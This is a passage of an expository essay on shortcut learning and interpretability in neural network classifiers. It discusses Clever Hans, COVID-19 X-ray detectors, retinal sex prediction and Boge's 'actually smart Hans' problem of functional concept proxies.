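Researchers often compare networks that rely on shortcuts to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Hans was responding to the questioner's small, unintended movements. He failed when the questioner did not know the answer, much as the COVID-19 detectors failed when the X-rays came from unfamiliar hospitals. The comparison is inexact because the detectors probably used some real signs of disease alongside the markers, whereas Hans could not do arithmetic at all.

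The retinal and COVID-19 cases show that a highly accurate classifier can rely on either a real feature or a shortcut, just as the odd-sum task shows that a classifier can produce correct labels while misreading digits. They don't show how common each is, because researchers tend to investigate and publish surprising cases, and DeGrave and colleagues deliberately studied data that were close to the worst case for shortcut learning. To estimate how often medical classifiers rely on shortcuts, researchers would need to apply the same checks to a representative sample of them.

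Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, is more concerned with networks that are right for good reasons nobody understands. A network may find a predictive pattern that holds across large, complex data sets but that people cannot easily see and have no concept for. Scientists could then predict something accurately without being able to explain it or build a theory of it. Boge calls this the "actually smart Hans" problem.

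One of his examples is SciNet, a network that predicted the future position of a pendulum from its past positions. All the information had to pass through a layer of three units. The activation of one unit matched the spring constant in the physicists' equation for the pendulum, another matched the damping, and the third was hardly active. The researchers could recognize these quantities because they already knew them and could plot the units' activations against them. They could not have done this for a quantity unknown to physics.

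Boge thinks such networks have "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts. These are parts of a network that function like a concept in some tasks but fail in others where a real concept would succeed. For example, some units in a network that generated pictures of bedrooms produced meaningless grayish-violet smudges. Boge argues that a system that treats smudges and beds as equally part of a bedroom has learned which pixels go together but not what a bed is. A critic could reply that people also make odd associations without losing the concept involved, or that the network has concepts unlike ours. Boge finds the second reply far-fetched. He also thinks that having only proxies makes the problem worse, because a system with real concepts might be able to explain its discovery.

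The five differences between men's and women's retinas that Delavari and colleagues confirmed required no new concepts. Doctors already knew about blood vessel length and retinal brightness, and only had to compare them between the sexes. Predicting sex from the retina otherwise looks like an example of Boge's problem, since the signal carries over to a new hospital and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the features behind it as elusive.

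The rest of the signal could consist of more differences like these. If each separated the sexes by a quarter of a standard deviation and all were independent, about 110 of them would give an AUC of 0.97. Doctors could then have a concept for every feature the network used and still fail to match its accuracy, because nobody could weigh 110 small differences by eye.
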